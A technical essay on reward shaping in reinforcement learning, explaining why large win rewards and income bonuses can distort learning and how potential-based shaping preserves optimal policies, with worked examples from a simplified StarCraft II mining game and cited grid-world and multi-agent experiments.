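The required win reward depends on how long the game can last and how fast the agent can mine. If the invented game could last 5,400 steps, as a half-hour game did for the agents of Vinyals and colleagues, and nothing else changed, the win would have to be worth more than 539.5 under the income bonus and nearly 146,000 under the holding bonus. If the agent learns to mine twice as fast during training, the required win reward roughly doubles, so a value that was large enough at first may become too small.

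A larger win reward also doesn't discourage delay when a late win is certain, because early and late attackers both collect it. It does make the agent less willing to gamble. With a win worth $V$, the indifference probability becomes $1 - 120w/V$, so at a weight of 0.01 and a win worth 10 it is 0.88. A win worth 1 with a weight of 0.001 gave the same answer because only the ratio of the bonus to the win matters. As Wu and colleagues note of their own penalty, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policies unchanged.

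The best policy depends only on the ratio between the rewards, but their absolute size also affects training. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that in many algorithms the size of each update grows in proportion to the returns, so a learning rate that suits small returns may be far too high for large ones. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in the part of the network that predicts returns. *Gym-μRTS* avoids very large rewards for winning and losing for this reason, though it calls its evidence anecdotal.

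In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) directly measured how the size of rewards affects learning in Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a ball. The agent used A2C, an algorithm closely related to the one used on StarCraft II in 2017. With ordinary rewards, A2C scored 0.993, where 1 is perfect play and 0 is random. When Luo multiplied every reward by 1,000, the score fell to 0.002, although the best policy was the same. In miniature versions of Breakout and Freeway, making rewards 100 times larger reduced A2C's performance by about 8% and 30%, respectively.

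Clipping, a common protection against large rewards, can completely undo the remedy. If the software cuts every reward above 1 down to 1, a win worth 10 counts as 1 again, and the miner once more has the higher score, 2.0 to 1.5. Some Atari agents keep only the sign of each reward. Under that rule, each step of mining counts as much as the win, and the miner scores higher by 20 to 6.

PopArt, a method introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), avoids this by rescaling the updates and leaving the rewards unchanged. It tracks the average and spread of the returns and adjusts the network so that its forecasts, converted back to the original units, stay the same. In Luo's test with rewards multiplied by a thousand, PopArt raised the score from 0.002 to 0.996. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports a similar benefit across 57 Atari games.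 When reward clipping was removed, the ordinary agent's median score fell from about 60% of human level to nearly zero, while the PopArt agent's fell only from 110% to 101%.

These experiments changed the scale of a game's existing rewards. Combining a huge win reward with tiny mining rewards is a somewhat different problem, and rescaling may not solve it. In the 5,400-step version of the game, a win worth 540 is 5,400 times the reward for a step of mining. Once the algorithm has scaled its updates to fit the win, the mining reward may be too small to teach the agent anything, which would defeat the purpose of the bonus. Luo's results give some support to this worry, since A2C scored close to zero with or without PopArt when every reward was divided by 1,000.

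## What does the potential-based shaping theorem guarantee?

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that one form of shaping reward never changes which policies are best, however large the reward is and whatever the rules of the game. A designer who uses this form therefore has no break-even weight to stay below. The theorem doesn't cover whether or how fast the agent learns.

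### Riding in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of these experiments in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 theorem.

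Klassen reduces this to four positions in a row, with a goal at the right-hand end. The move into the goal has a reward of 100, and every other move has a reward of -1. If each move to the right that stops short of the goal also earns a bonus of 3, its total reward is 2. A step back still has a reward of -1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without a discount or a time limit, it can repeat this until it has earned more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal.

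Rewarding a soccer agent for touching the ball creates a similar loophole. A player has to touch the ball to score, but the agent can collect more of this reward by standing next to the ball and tapping it repeatedly than by shooting.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, reproduced the bicycle failure on two small grid maps. The agent saw only a 7×7 patch of the map and had to reach a goal through the single gap in a wall or a line of lava. One group of agents got a bonus for every reduction in straight-line distance to the goal, with no deduction for moving away. None of these 20 agents learned the task, and nearly all of their test games contained a loop. When the researchers put the same distance into the form that the theorem requires, all ten agents learned on the wall map and seven of ten learned on the lava map. Since both groups used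 the same distance, the difference in results came from the form of the bonus.

An income bonus for minerals has the same flaw, because it deducts nothing when the minerals are gone again.

### Charging for the way back

The remedy is to deduct as much for moving away as the agent earned for getting closer. The designer picks a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds this reward when the agent goes from state $s$ to state $s'$:

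$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's example, the four positions get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ is 1. A step right still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now adds a penalty of 3. Going forward and back totals −2, as it did before the designer added any bonus. For the soccer agent, Φ could be 1 while it touches the ball and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the agent gets 0.99 for making contact and −1 for losing it, so tapping the ball repeatedly no longer earns a net bonus.

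The theorem applies to any *Markov decision process*, the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Adding $F$ to the task's own reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. This is true whether Φ is a good measure of progress, a bad one or a random number for each state.

### Why it works

Suppose a game passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_3$. The shaping rewards for these three steps, each with its discount, are

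$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big].$$

The first bracket adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second takes it away. The second adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ and the third takes that away. Only $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The same cancellation happens over any number of steps $T$:

$$F(s_0,s_1)+\gamma F(s_1,s_2)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}F(s_{T-1},s_T) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

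Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Its first term disappears if the designer sets Φ to 0 at the end of the game. In a game that never ends, it shrinks towards 0 as long as γ is below 1 and Φ stays within some fixed limits. If $G$ is the return without shaping, the return with shaping is therefore

$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent cannot influence its starting state, so the expected return of every policy shifts by the same amount. If the game can start in several states, the shift is the average of Φ over them, which is also the same for every policy.

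Potential-based shaping preserves the order of all policies, not just which one is best, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. This matters because agents in large games never reach an optimal policy. If one mediocre policy had a return 0.2 higher than another before shaping, it still does afterwards. The derivation doesn't depend on how the game gets from one state to the next, so *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) can state the result for every possible set of game dynamics.

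Many algorithms choose actions by their *Q-values*. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy π from then on. To see what shaping does to it, start the telescoping sum at $s$ instead of $s_0$. The shaping rewards still to come add up to $-\Phi(s)$, whatever the agent does first, so

$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Every action available in that state loses the same amount, so if training a soldier was worth 0.1 more than sending a worker to mine, it still is.

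Klassen's lecture derives this for optimal play from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action by what follows it:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Here $R$ is the task's reward and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible next states. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the average and take it away again:

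$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped game, with $Q^*-\Phi$ in place of the Q-value. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so $Q^*-\Phi$ is the optimal Q-value under shaping.

The formula also gives the ideal potential, which is $V^*(s)$, the return from state $s$ under the best possible play. If Φ equals $V^*$, the best action in every state has a shaped value of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. On average, the reward for a single step would then be enough to tell good moves from mistakes. In StarCraft II, $V^*$ is roughly the result a perfect player could expect from the current position. Nobody knows how to compute that, and a count of minerals is a very crude substitute.

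A potential can also be based on milestones. Klassen describes a test from the 1999 paper in which an agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order on a grid before going to the goal. The potential rises by the same amount with each flag. A designer could treat building a first barracks or a second base the same way.

### A loop can still earn something

Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent going round in a loop can earn plenty of shaping reward on single steps, and that the theorem only rules out a net gain over the whole loop.

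When γ is below 1, even the total for a loop isn't exactly zero. For a loop of $L$ steps that begins and ends in state $s$, the telescoping sum gives

$$(\gamma^L-1)\,\Phi(s).$$

Suppose an agent has 100 minerals, Φ is 0.01 per mineral held, and γ is 0.99. It spends 50 minerals on an army, loses the army, and mines the 50 back over the next five steps. The shaping reward is −0.505 for the purchase and between 0.090 and 0.094 for each mining step. The discounted sum of the six rewards is −0.059.

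If Φ is negative, the total shaping reward for a loop is positive. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, the potential was −1 at the start and rose as the agent got closer to the goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent that walked into a wall on its first move and stayed in place earned a shaping reward of 0.01.

That looks like the bicycle problem again, but it isn't, because the agent also has to take into account what comes after the loop. It is back in state $s$, and from there the remaining shaping rewards are worth $-\Phi(s)$, as they were before. They now lie $L$ steps further in the future, though, so they count for less:

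$$(\gamma^L-1)\,\Phi(s)-\gamma^L\,\Phi(s) = -\Phi(s)$$

The agent ends up with exactly the shaping reward it would have had without looping, because it later loses whatever it collects during the loop.

### The 20-step game with a potential

In the 20-step game, an income bonus of 0.01 per mineral gave the miner a higher return than the early attacker, and the late attacker a higher return than either. Suppose the designer uses the potential Φ = 0.01 × minerals held instead, with Φ = 0 once the game is over. Without discounting, each strategy earns the following:

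| Strategy | While mining | Buying the army | End of the game | Reward for winning | Return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacker | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Late attacker | +1.7 | −0.5 | −1.2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Miner | +1.9 | 0 | −1.9 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker has no minerals left when it wins, so it loses no shaping reward when the game ends. The late attacker still has 120 minerals at the end, so it loses 1.2. The miner earns 0.1 on each of its first 19 steps and has 190 minerals after them. Its 20th step ends the game, where the potential is 0, so it loses the 1.9 it has earned.

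The returns are 1.0 for both attackers and 0 for the miner, the same as with a reward only for winning. A weight of 10 per mineral would give the same returns. If the game began with 50 minerals in the bank, shaping at the original weight would lower every return by 0.5 and leave the differences between them unchanged.

Shaping doesn't give the agent a reason to attack earlier, either. Without discounting, the early and late attacks have the same return after shaping because they had the same return in the original game. With γ = 0.99, an early win is worth 0.932 at the start, a late win 0.826 and a draw 0, with or without the potential.

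In effect, the agent receives a reward equal to the value of its minerals when it gathers them and loses that reward when it spends them or when the game ends, so it can't keep any of it. Strictly speaking, this happens at every step, since the shaping reward, as Müller and Kudenko describe it, adds the potential of the new state and subtracts it again on the next step.

With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 1 for 100 minerals, an agent that holds 100 minerals gets a shaping reward of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at each step. This doesn't favor spending sooner, because the agent also gets a negative shaping reward when it spends the minerals, and that reward is discounted more the later it comes. The two effects cancel exactly, so the total discounted shaping reward is the same whether the agent spends at once or waits. Whether it should wait depends only on how the army it could buy affects its chance of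 winning.

### What the agent gains from a loan it must repay

Shaping rewards can help even though they cancel, because an untrained agent receives them before it has learned that it will lose them later. Until it learns this, they push it towards states with a high potential.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this precise for Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated Q-value for every state and action. After each step, it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Wiewiora compared two learners. The first gets the shaping reward and starts with the estimates $Q_0(s,a)$. The second gets no shaping reward but starts with $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)$.

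If $r$ is the task's reward, the first learner's error after the first step is

$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_0(s',a')-Q_0(s,a).$$

The second learner's error is

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q_0(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big]-\big[Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big].$$

Φ(s′) is the same for every action in the next state, so it can be taken out of the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both learners therefore change their tables by the same amount, at this step and every later one, as long as they go through the same experiences. In any state, one learner's estimates differ from the other's only by the constant Φ(s). The two therefore also choose actions in the same way under any rule that depends only on the differences between actions' estimates, as almost all common rules do.

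So for this kind of learner, a potential is a first guess at how good each state is. The theorem is then much less surprising, because the guess doesn't change the game and a learner with enough experience will correct it.

But the guess can waste a lot of training. In the 20-step game without discounting, no state is worth more than 1, the reward for a win. A potential of 0.01 per mineral amounts to a first guess of 1.9 for a state with 190 minerals. A learner that starts with this guess will tend to hoard minerals, even though hoarding is not the best policy under this reward, and will stop only after it has tried the mineral-rich states and lowered its estimates for them.

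Wiewiora similarly warns that in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, estimates that start too low can make the time needed to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates start too high and the game has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) note that a very poor potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same.

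Agents for StarCraft II and Dota 2 use neural networks instead of tables, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that Wiewiora's equivalence carries over to them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that a related result holds for algorithms in which a network forecasts the return. If the shaped forecast is lower than the unshaped one by exactly Φ(s) in every state, training with and without shaping produces the same errors. In practice the match is only approximate, partly because their software rescales the rewards.

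Their experiments show how differently agents can learn even though the best policies are practically the same. (The 324-step time limit makes the match slightly inexact.) They compared training without shaping with training on two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest path around obstacles. With a smaller, 5×5 view, these were the success rates averaged over the whole of training, with ten agents in each cell:

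| Map | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Line of lava | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped greatly on the lava map, where agents without shaping mostly failed because they couldn't find the gap. On the wall map, agents without shaping had little room to improve, and both potentials did worse than no shaping. Only the straight-line potential's drop is statistically clear. The shortest-path potential's drop is larger, but it comes from three of its ten agents, which never learned, while the other seven did well.

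Those three moved in loops until time ran out. Without discounting, looping earned them more total reward than reaching the goal, because each step far from the goal gave a small reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected this was the cause and added a constant to the potential, which turned the small reward for standing still into a small penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, so the explanation was at best incomplete.

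### The converse

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, which people often overstate. If a shaping reward $F$ does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then for some transition rules and some task reward over the same states and actions, the best policy under the shaped reward is not the best policy for the task.

The theorem shows that no form of shaping reward other than a potential-based one is safe in every game. For any given reward of another form, one can construct a game in which it fails, but a particular gold bonus may still be safe in a particular game.

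An income bonus is not potential-based. Potential-based shaping must give the same discounted shaping reward to any two stretches of play with the same starting state, ending state and number of steps. Suppose one agent leaves its workers idle for ten steps. Another starts in the same state, mines 50 minerals in that time, spends them on soldiers and loses the soldiers, ending in the same state as the first. An income bonus of 0.01 per mineral gives the second agent up to 0.5 and the first nothing.

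Yet this bonus can be harmless. In the 20-step game with γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.008 per mineral is slightly too small to make delay worthwhile, so attacking early is still the best policy. If the workers brought in 20 minerals a step instead of 10, each extra step of mining would earn twice as much bonus, and the agent would do better to delay. The converse guarantees that a game like this exists. The theorem doesn't show whether the agent will play such a game, but a designer who knows the agent's game well enough can check.

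### Other harmless changes

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out every change of reward that keeps the optimal policies the same when the game is fixed. Let $R_1$ be the original reward and $R_2$ the new one. The optimal policies are the same exactly when there is some function Ψ of the state such that, for every state and action,

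$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\Psi(s')\big]\le\Psi(s),$$

with equality for the actions that are best under $R_1$ and for no others. Ψ(s) is then the highest return the agent can get from state $s$ under the new reward. The condition requires that the old best actions still achieve this return and that every other action falls short of it, by however little.

Potential-based shaping meets the condition with $\Psi = V^*-\Phi$. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also meets it, as does moving reward between an action's outcomes while keeping the average the same. For example, if a scout has an even chance of finding the enemy base, a designer can add 0.2 to the reward when the scout finds it and subtract 0.2 when it doesn't.

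The income bonus of 0.008 in the 20-step game belongs to this wider set and shows why a designer might not want to rely on that set. With γ = 0.9 and a reward only for winning, the early attack's return is 0.343 higher than the late attack's. The bonus cuts this lead to 0.004, whereas a potential would have left it at 0.343. The best policy stays the same, but a learning algorithm that estimates returns from noisy games would struggle to identify it.

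Skalse and colleagues make the same distinction formally. They consider a policy that can take any action but takes better ones more often, so it makes small mistakes often and large ones rarely. The only reward changes that preserve this policy's behavior are potential-based shaping, moving reward between outcomes, and combinations of the two. Skalse and colleagues also suggest it may be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies, since practical algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best one.

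Another way to widen the set is to let the reward depend on the whole history of the game. Bahrpeyma describes a method from 2024 called generalized reward matching. The designer can give the agent any bonus, including one for income, as long as all of it is deducted by the end of the game, with an increase to offset the discount, and no reward is deducted before the agent has received it. The deductions cancel the bonus as before, but the designer can now choose when to make them.

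Apart from potential-based shaping and scaling, the changes in the wider set are harmless only under certain rules of the game. Skalse and colleagues prove that a change that is harmless under one set of dynamics can produce almost any reward under another, in the states where the dynamics differ. In self-play, the opponent's behavior helps determine the next state, and that behavior changes throughout training. An income bonus that is harmless against an early opponent may therefore make hoarding the best policy against a later one, whereas the proof for potential-based shaping holds for any fixed opponent.

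## What does the theorem require of a bonus on gold or minerals in a real game?

The guarantee holds only if later deductions cancel all the shaping reward the agent has received by the time the game ends. The designer therefore has to set the potential to 0 at the end and use the learner's discount factor in the formula. A small error in either can make hoarding the better strategy again. Even with a correct potential, an agent can learn slowly or badly.

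### Minerals left over at the end

Over a game of $N$ steps, the shaping rewards add up to $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can influence the first term because it can influence how many minerals it has in the final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this term can change the best policy. In its example, one final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The agent should choose the first. With shaping, the first is worth $100+10\gamma$ and the second $1000\gamma$, so the agent chooses the second whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

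The same thing happens in the 20-step game if the designer forgets that the last step is special. These are the returns without discounting, with a potential of 0.01 per mineral held:

| Treatment of the last step | Attacker | Late attacker | Miner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Potential set to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Potential computed from the minerals as usual | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| No shaping reward on the last step | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

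In the second row the miner again gets 2.0, twice as much as the agent that wins early. The potential is again a stock-change bonus.

Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, which Grześ himself had proposed in his 2010 doctoral thesis, fails because the agent then keeps the potential of the state just before the end. The miner has 190 minerals at that point, so it keeps 1.9.

Without discounting, the final states can have any potential, as long as it is the same for all of them. With discounting, a shared potential of $C$ adds $\gamma^N C$ to the return of a game that lasts $N$ steps. A positive $C$ therefore favors short games and a negative $C$ favors long ones, so 0 is the safe choice.

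The potential must be zero when a particular game ends. A position with 190 minerals has a potential of 1.9 if play continues and 0 if the game ends there. Bahrpeyma warns that when a neural network learns the potential, the designer has to impose this zero explicitly, because training doesn't guarantee it.

### Time limits

Many designers stop a training game after a fixed number of steps. Grześ treats this cut-off like any other ending, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* also requires a potential of 0 there. This is correct when the algorithm counts no rewards after the cut-off. In the 2017 StarCraft II experiments, a game that reached 30 minutes ended in a tie with a reward of 0, so a potential based on minerals would have had to drop to 0 then.

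Other algorithms treat the cut-off as an interruption. They add the network's forecast of the return from the last state, as if the game went on. The potential must then keep its usual value. If $V(s_N)$ is the return still to come without shaping, an accurate forecast with shaping is $V(s_N)-\Phi(s_N)$, and the total shaping reward plus the discounted forecast is

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)+\gamma^N\big[V(s_N)-\Phi(s_N)\big]=\gamma^N V(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

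The leftover minerals cancel. A designer who also set the potential to 0 would deduct them twice, and the agent would learn that holding many minerals near the cut-off is bad.

A pause to update the network does not end the episode either. Setting the potential to zero at each update would have penalised the A3C agents of 2017 for their savings every 14 seconds.

### The same discount factor in both places

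Devlin and Kudenko (2011) specify in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that the γ in the shaping formula must be the one the learner uses. Grześ notes that the plain difference $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which leaves γ out, is not safe in every game. This mistake is easy to make because "reward the change in minerals" sounds like the same idea.

If the learner discounts by γ and the potential is 0 at the end, the plain differences add up to

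$$-\Phi(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\big[\Phi(s_1)+\gamma\,\Phi(s_2)+\dots+\gamma^{N-2}\Phi(s_{N-1})\big].$$

The bracket contains the potential at every step, so the agent in effect gets a bonus of $(1-\gamma)\Phi$ per step for holding resources. With γ = 0.99, that is 1% of the value of the resources it holds each time it acts.

The plain difference changes the best policy in the 20-step game. With γ = 0.99, it raises the return of the early attack from 0.932 to 0.947 and that of the late attack from 0.826 to 0.984. The agent now gets a higher return by saving its minerals and winning at the last moment, even though the designer set the final potential to 0.

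The opposite error, a shaping γ lower than the learner's, discourages saving. Suppose the designer raises the learner's γ to 0.9997, as OpenAI did during one Dota 2 run, but leaves 0.99 in the shaping formula. An agent whose gold has a potential of 1 then loses about 0.0097 per step for keeping it. If it saves for a hundred steps to buy an expensive item, it loses almost as much as it would gain from a win worth 1.

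### Gold that counts when it comes in and never when it goes out

At first sight, an income bonus seems to fit the theorem. Let $L(s)$ be all the gold the agent has earned since the game began, whether or not it still has it. A bonus of $w$ per unit gained is then

$$F(s,s')=w\,L(s')-w\,L(s),$$

a difference of potentials with $\Phi=wL$. The potential has to be a function of the state, so the state must include the running total, but adding a counter doesn't change the game.

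The guarantee fails at the end of the game because lifetime gold never goes down and is never reset. Without discounting, the leftover term is therefore $w$ times everything the agent ever earned. In the 20-step game with $w=0.01$, the miner's 2.0 still beats the early attacker's 1.5. If the learner discounts, the formula is also missing γ, which gives the agent a further incentive to earn its gold early.

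A designer could restore the guarantee by including the missing γ and deducting the whole lifetime total on the last step. Buying an army would then not reduce the agent's reward at the moment of purchase, as it would with a potential based on unspent minerals. But the final deduction can be very large. In a 5,400-step version of the game, with the same 10 minerals a step and no discounting, an agent that mined nearly the whole time would receive about −539 on the last step for a win and −540 for a draw. The difference between winning and drawing is still 1, as it should be, but the network would have to predict these totals to within a fraction of a percent to distinguish the two outcomes.

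An agent won't necessarily hoard just because the theorem's guarantee is missing. OpenAI Five had a gold reward that counted only gains, and it still played to win.

### Teammates and opponents

When several players are learning, there is usually no single best policy, because each player's best policy depends on what the others do. The usual substitute is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can get a higher return by changing only their own policy.

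Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping does not change the equilibria of a multiplayer game. The single-agent proof applies to each player when the other players' policies are fixed, so a policy that was a best reply to theirs before shaping is still one afterwards. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi independently proved the same result in 2011. According to Grześ, they let each player have its own potential, such as its own gold, and also proved that no other form of shaping preserves the equilibria in all such games.

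Players in StarCraft II and Dota 2 don't see the whole state. Devlin and Kudenko expect the equilibria to stay the same in this case too, if the potential depends on what the agent observes. A player can always see its own gold, so a potential based on gold meets that condition.

But a game can have several equilibria, and the proof doesn't determine which one the players will learn. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two cooperating agents. The first agent chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a risky one. If it takes the risk, each agent picks one of two actions, and they get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risk and matching.

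They ran 100,000 games of training and repeated this 100 times for each kind of reward:

- Without shaping, the agents ended up with the 10 in 72% of cases.
- With a potential that was highest for a successful match, they did so every time.
- With a potential that was highest for a mismatch, they never did, and settled for the safe 9.

In the last case the agents did not learn to mismatch, because mismatching was not an equilibrium before shaping and so could not be one afterwards. They did learn to mismatch when Devlin and Kudenko instead gave them a fixed bonus each time they reached the mismatch, with no deduction for leaving it.

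Grześ used the same game to show that the potential of the final state matters here too. If play stops as soon as the agents mismatch, and that state keeps a large enough potential, mismatching becomes a new equilibrium.

A gold potential could steer a Dota 2 team the way the bad potential steered these agents. Suppose an attack works only if all five heroes join in, and collecting gold separately is a tolerable alternative. Both can be equilibria, since a hero who attacks alone will die. A gold potential pushes the untrained heroes towards collecting, and they may never try a joint attack often enough to learn that it is better. This is less of a worry in a two-player game where one side's win is the other's loss, because each player's expected result is the same in every equilibrium, though self-play may still fail to reach one.

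### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want minerals to count for less as the agent improves, or as a game goes on. The early proofs assumed that the potential of a state never changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed that assumption. If $\Phi_k$ is the potential in force at step $k$, the shaping reward has to be

$$F_k(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s')-\Phi_k(s).$$

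The agent must lose the potential of its old state, calculated at the old rate, and gain the potential of its new state, calculated at the new rate. This way, it later gives back each amount it receives.

Suppose the agent holds 100 minerals when the weight drops from 0.01 to 0.005 per mineral, and there is no discounting. The correct shaping reward for that step is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, even if the agent does nothing. If the software uses the new weight for both terms, the reward is 0. The agent then keeps an extra 0.5, because it received 1.0 for those minerals and will lose only 0.5 when it spends them. When the drop comes at a fixed minute of every game, the agent gains by hoarding minerals until then. A designer can avoid this by changing the weight only between games, since each game then has a single potential.

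Many algorithms store past steps and train on them again later, which can also mix old and new potentials. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the software recomputes only the new state's potential and leaves the old state's as recorded, the cancellation fails. If it recomputes both with the current potential, each stored step again has a valid shaping reward. But the learner then faces a series of slightly different problems, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it will learn under those conditions.

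Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a model that can interpret images to compare pairs of pictures from a robot task and pick the one closer to the goal. A network learns a potential from these choices as training proceeds, and the software recalculates all the stored shaping rewards after every update.

Bahrpeyma adds that if the potential depends on the learner itself, for example on its network's current forecast of the return, the theorem applies only to a larger process that includes the learner's changing internal state. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the best policies in the original game remain the best once the bonus is added.

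### A preserved optimum and a finite training budget

The theorem doesn't predict which policy an agent will reach in a limited training time. Bahrpeyma distinguishes between whether a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original one and whether the shaped problem is easier. Researchers have a general answer to the first question but only partial answers to the second.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, studied Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with such rare rewards that agents usually need a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. Such a bonus can distract the agent from the score. Three existing methods adjust the bonus so that the optimal policies stay the same, but none of them outperformed the unadjusted bonus. Keeping the optimal policies the same doesn't ensure that an agent will learn a useful policy before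 training ends.

### How large the potential should be

The theorem holds at any scale of the potential, but the scale matters a good deal in training. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain why for Q-learning. Before training, every action has the same estimated value $Q_0$. The first update raises an action's estimate if its shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_0$ and lowers it otherwise. Ideally, wins and steps to a higher potential raise the estimate, and everything else lowers it.

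For an agent that starts with $Q_0=0$ and gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, this means the potential before the final step must lie between 0 and 1. The upper limit exists because the agent loses its whole potential when the game ends. In the 20-step game, the late attacker wins with 120 minerals in the bank. At 0.01 per mineral, its winning move has a shaped reward of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the first time the agent wins this way, it learns to avoid the winning move. One more step of mining would have brought +0.1. With enough training, the agent would learn that the deduction comes eventually whatever it does, but a weight below about 0.005 would have prevented the initial mistake.

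A real game has no fixed cap on minerals, so no fixed weight per mineral is certain to keep the bonus under the theorem's limit. In their 2026 system, Müller and Kudenko pass the potential through a function that cannot exceed 1 and multiply the result by 0.9, which keeps it below the goal's reward of 1. A designer could do the same with a mineral count.

Small gains are harder to fix. With a positive potential, a step that raises it by δ still has a negative shaping reward if

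$$\delta<\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s).$$

With γ = 0.99, a gain has to be more than about 1% of what the agent already has to earn a positive reward. An agent that mines 10 minerals a step gets a negative reward for mining once it has more than 990. Changing the weight per mineral doesn't help, because it scales the potential before and after the gain by the same factor. The remedy in the 2025 paper is a potential that grows exponentially. With a suitable offset, the smallest gain that earns a positive reward is then the same however much the agent has.

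### Adding a constant

The offset is a constant that the designer adds to the potential of every state except the final ones. It doesn't affect which states the potential prefers. If the constant is $b/(\gamma-1)$, every shaping reward before the last step changes by $b$, and the recommended value is

$$b=(1-\gamma)Q_0-r,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward per step. This cancels the effect of the starting estimates and of any fixed reward or penalty for each step.

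Experiments on small grids show that an agent's starting estimates can matter a great deal. One experiment used the ideal potential, which is the value of each state under perfect play. On a 25×25 grid, agents whose estimates started at −1 or 1 still failed to settle on a good route in 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 learned fast but took much longer to become reliable, and starting at 0.01 solved that problem.

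Another experiment based the potential on the exact distance to the goal. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, the agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if $b$ had the recommended value. When the reward was instead a penalty of 1 per step, agents with the recommended value either succeeded very quickly or not at all. With γ = 0.95 and $Q_0=0$, the recommended value lowers every potential before the end by 20, which makes any ending attractive, including the cut-off at 250 steps. Some agents moved back and forth around a spot where an earlier game had run out of time.

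A StarCraft II designer could run into this by adding a small time penalty to discourage hoarding. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, γ = 0.99 and estimates that start at 0, the recommended offset lowers each potential by 1. An agent with few minerals then gets a shaped reward near 0 for a loss worth −1, so early in training it has almost no signal that losing is bad.

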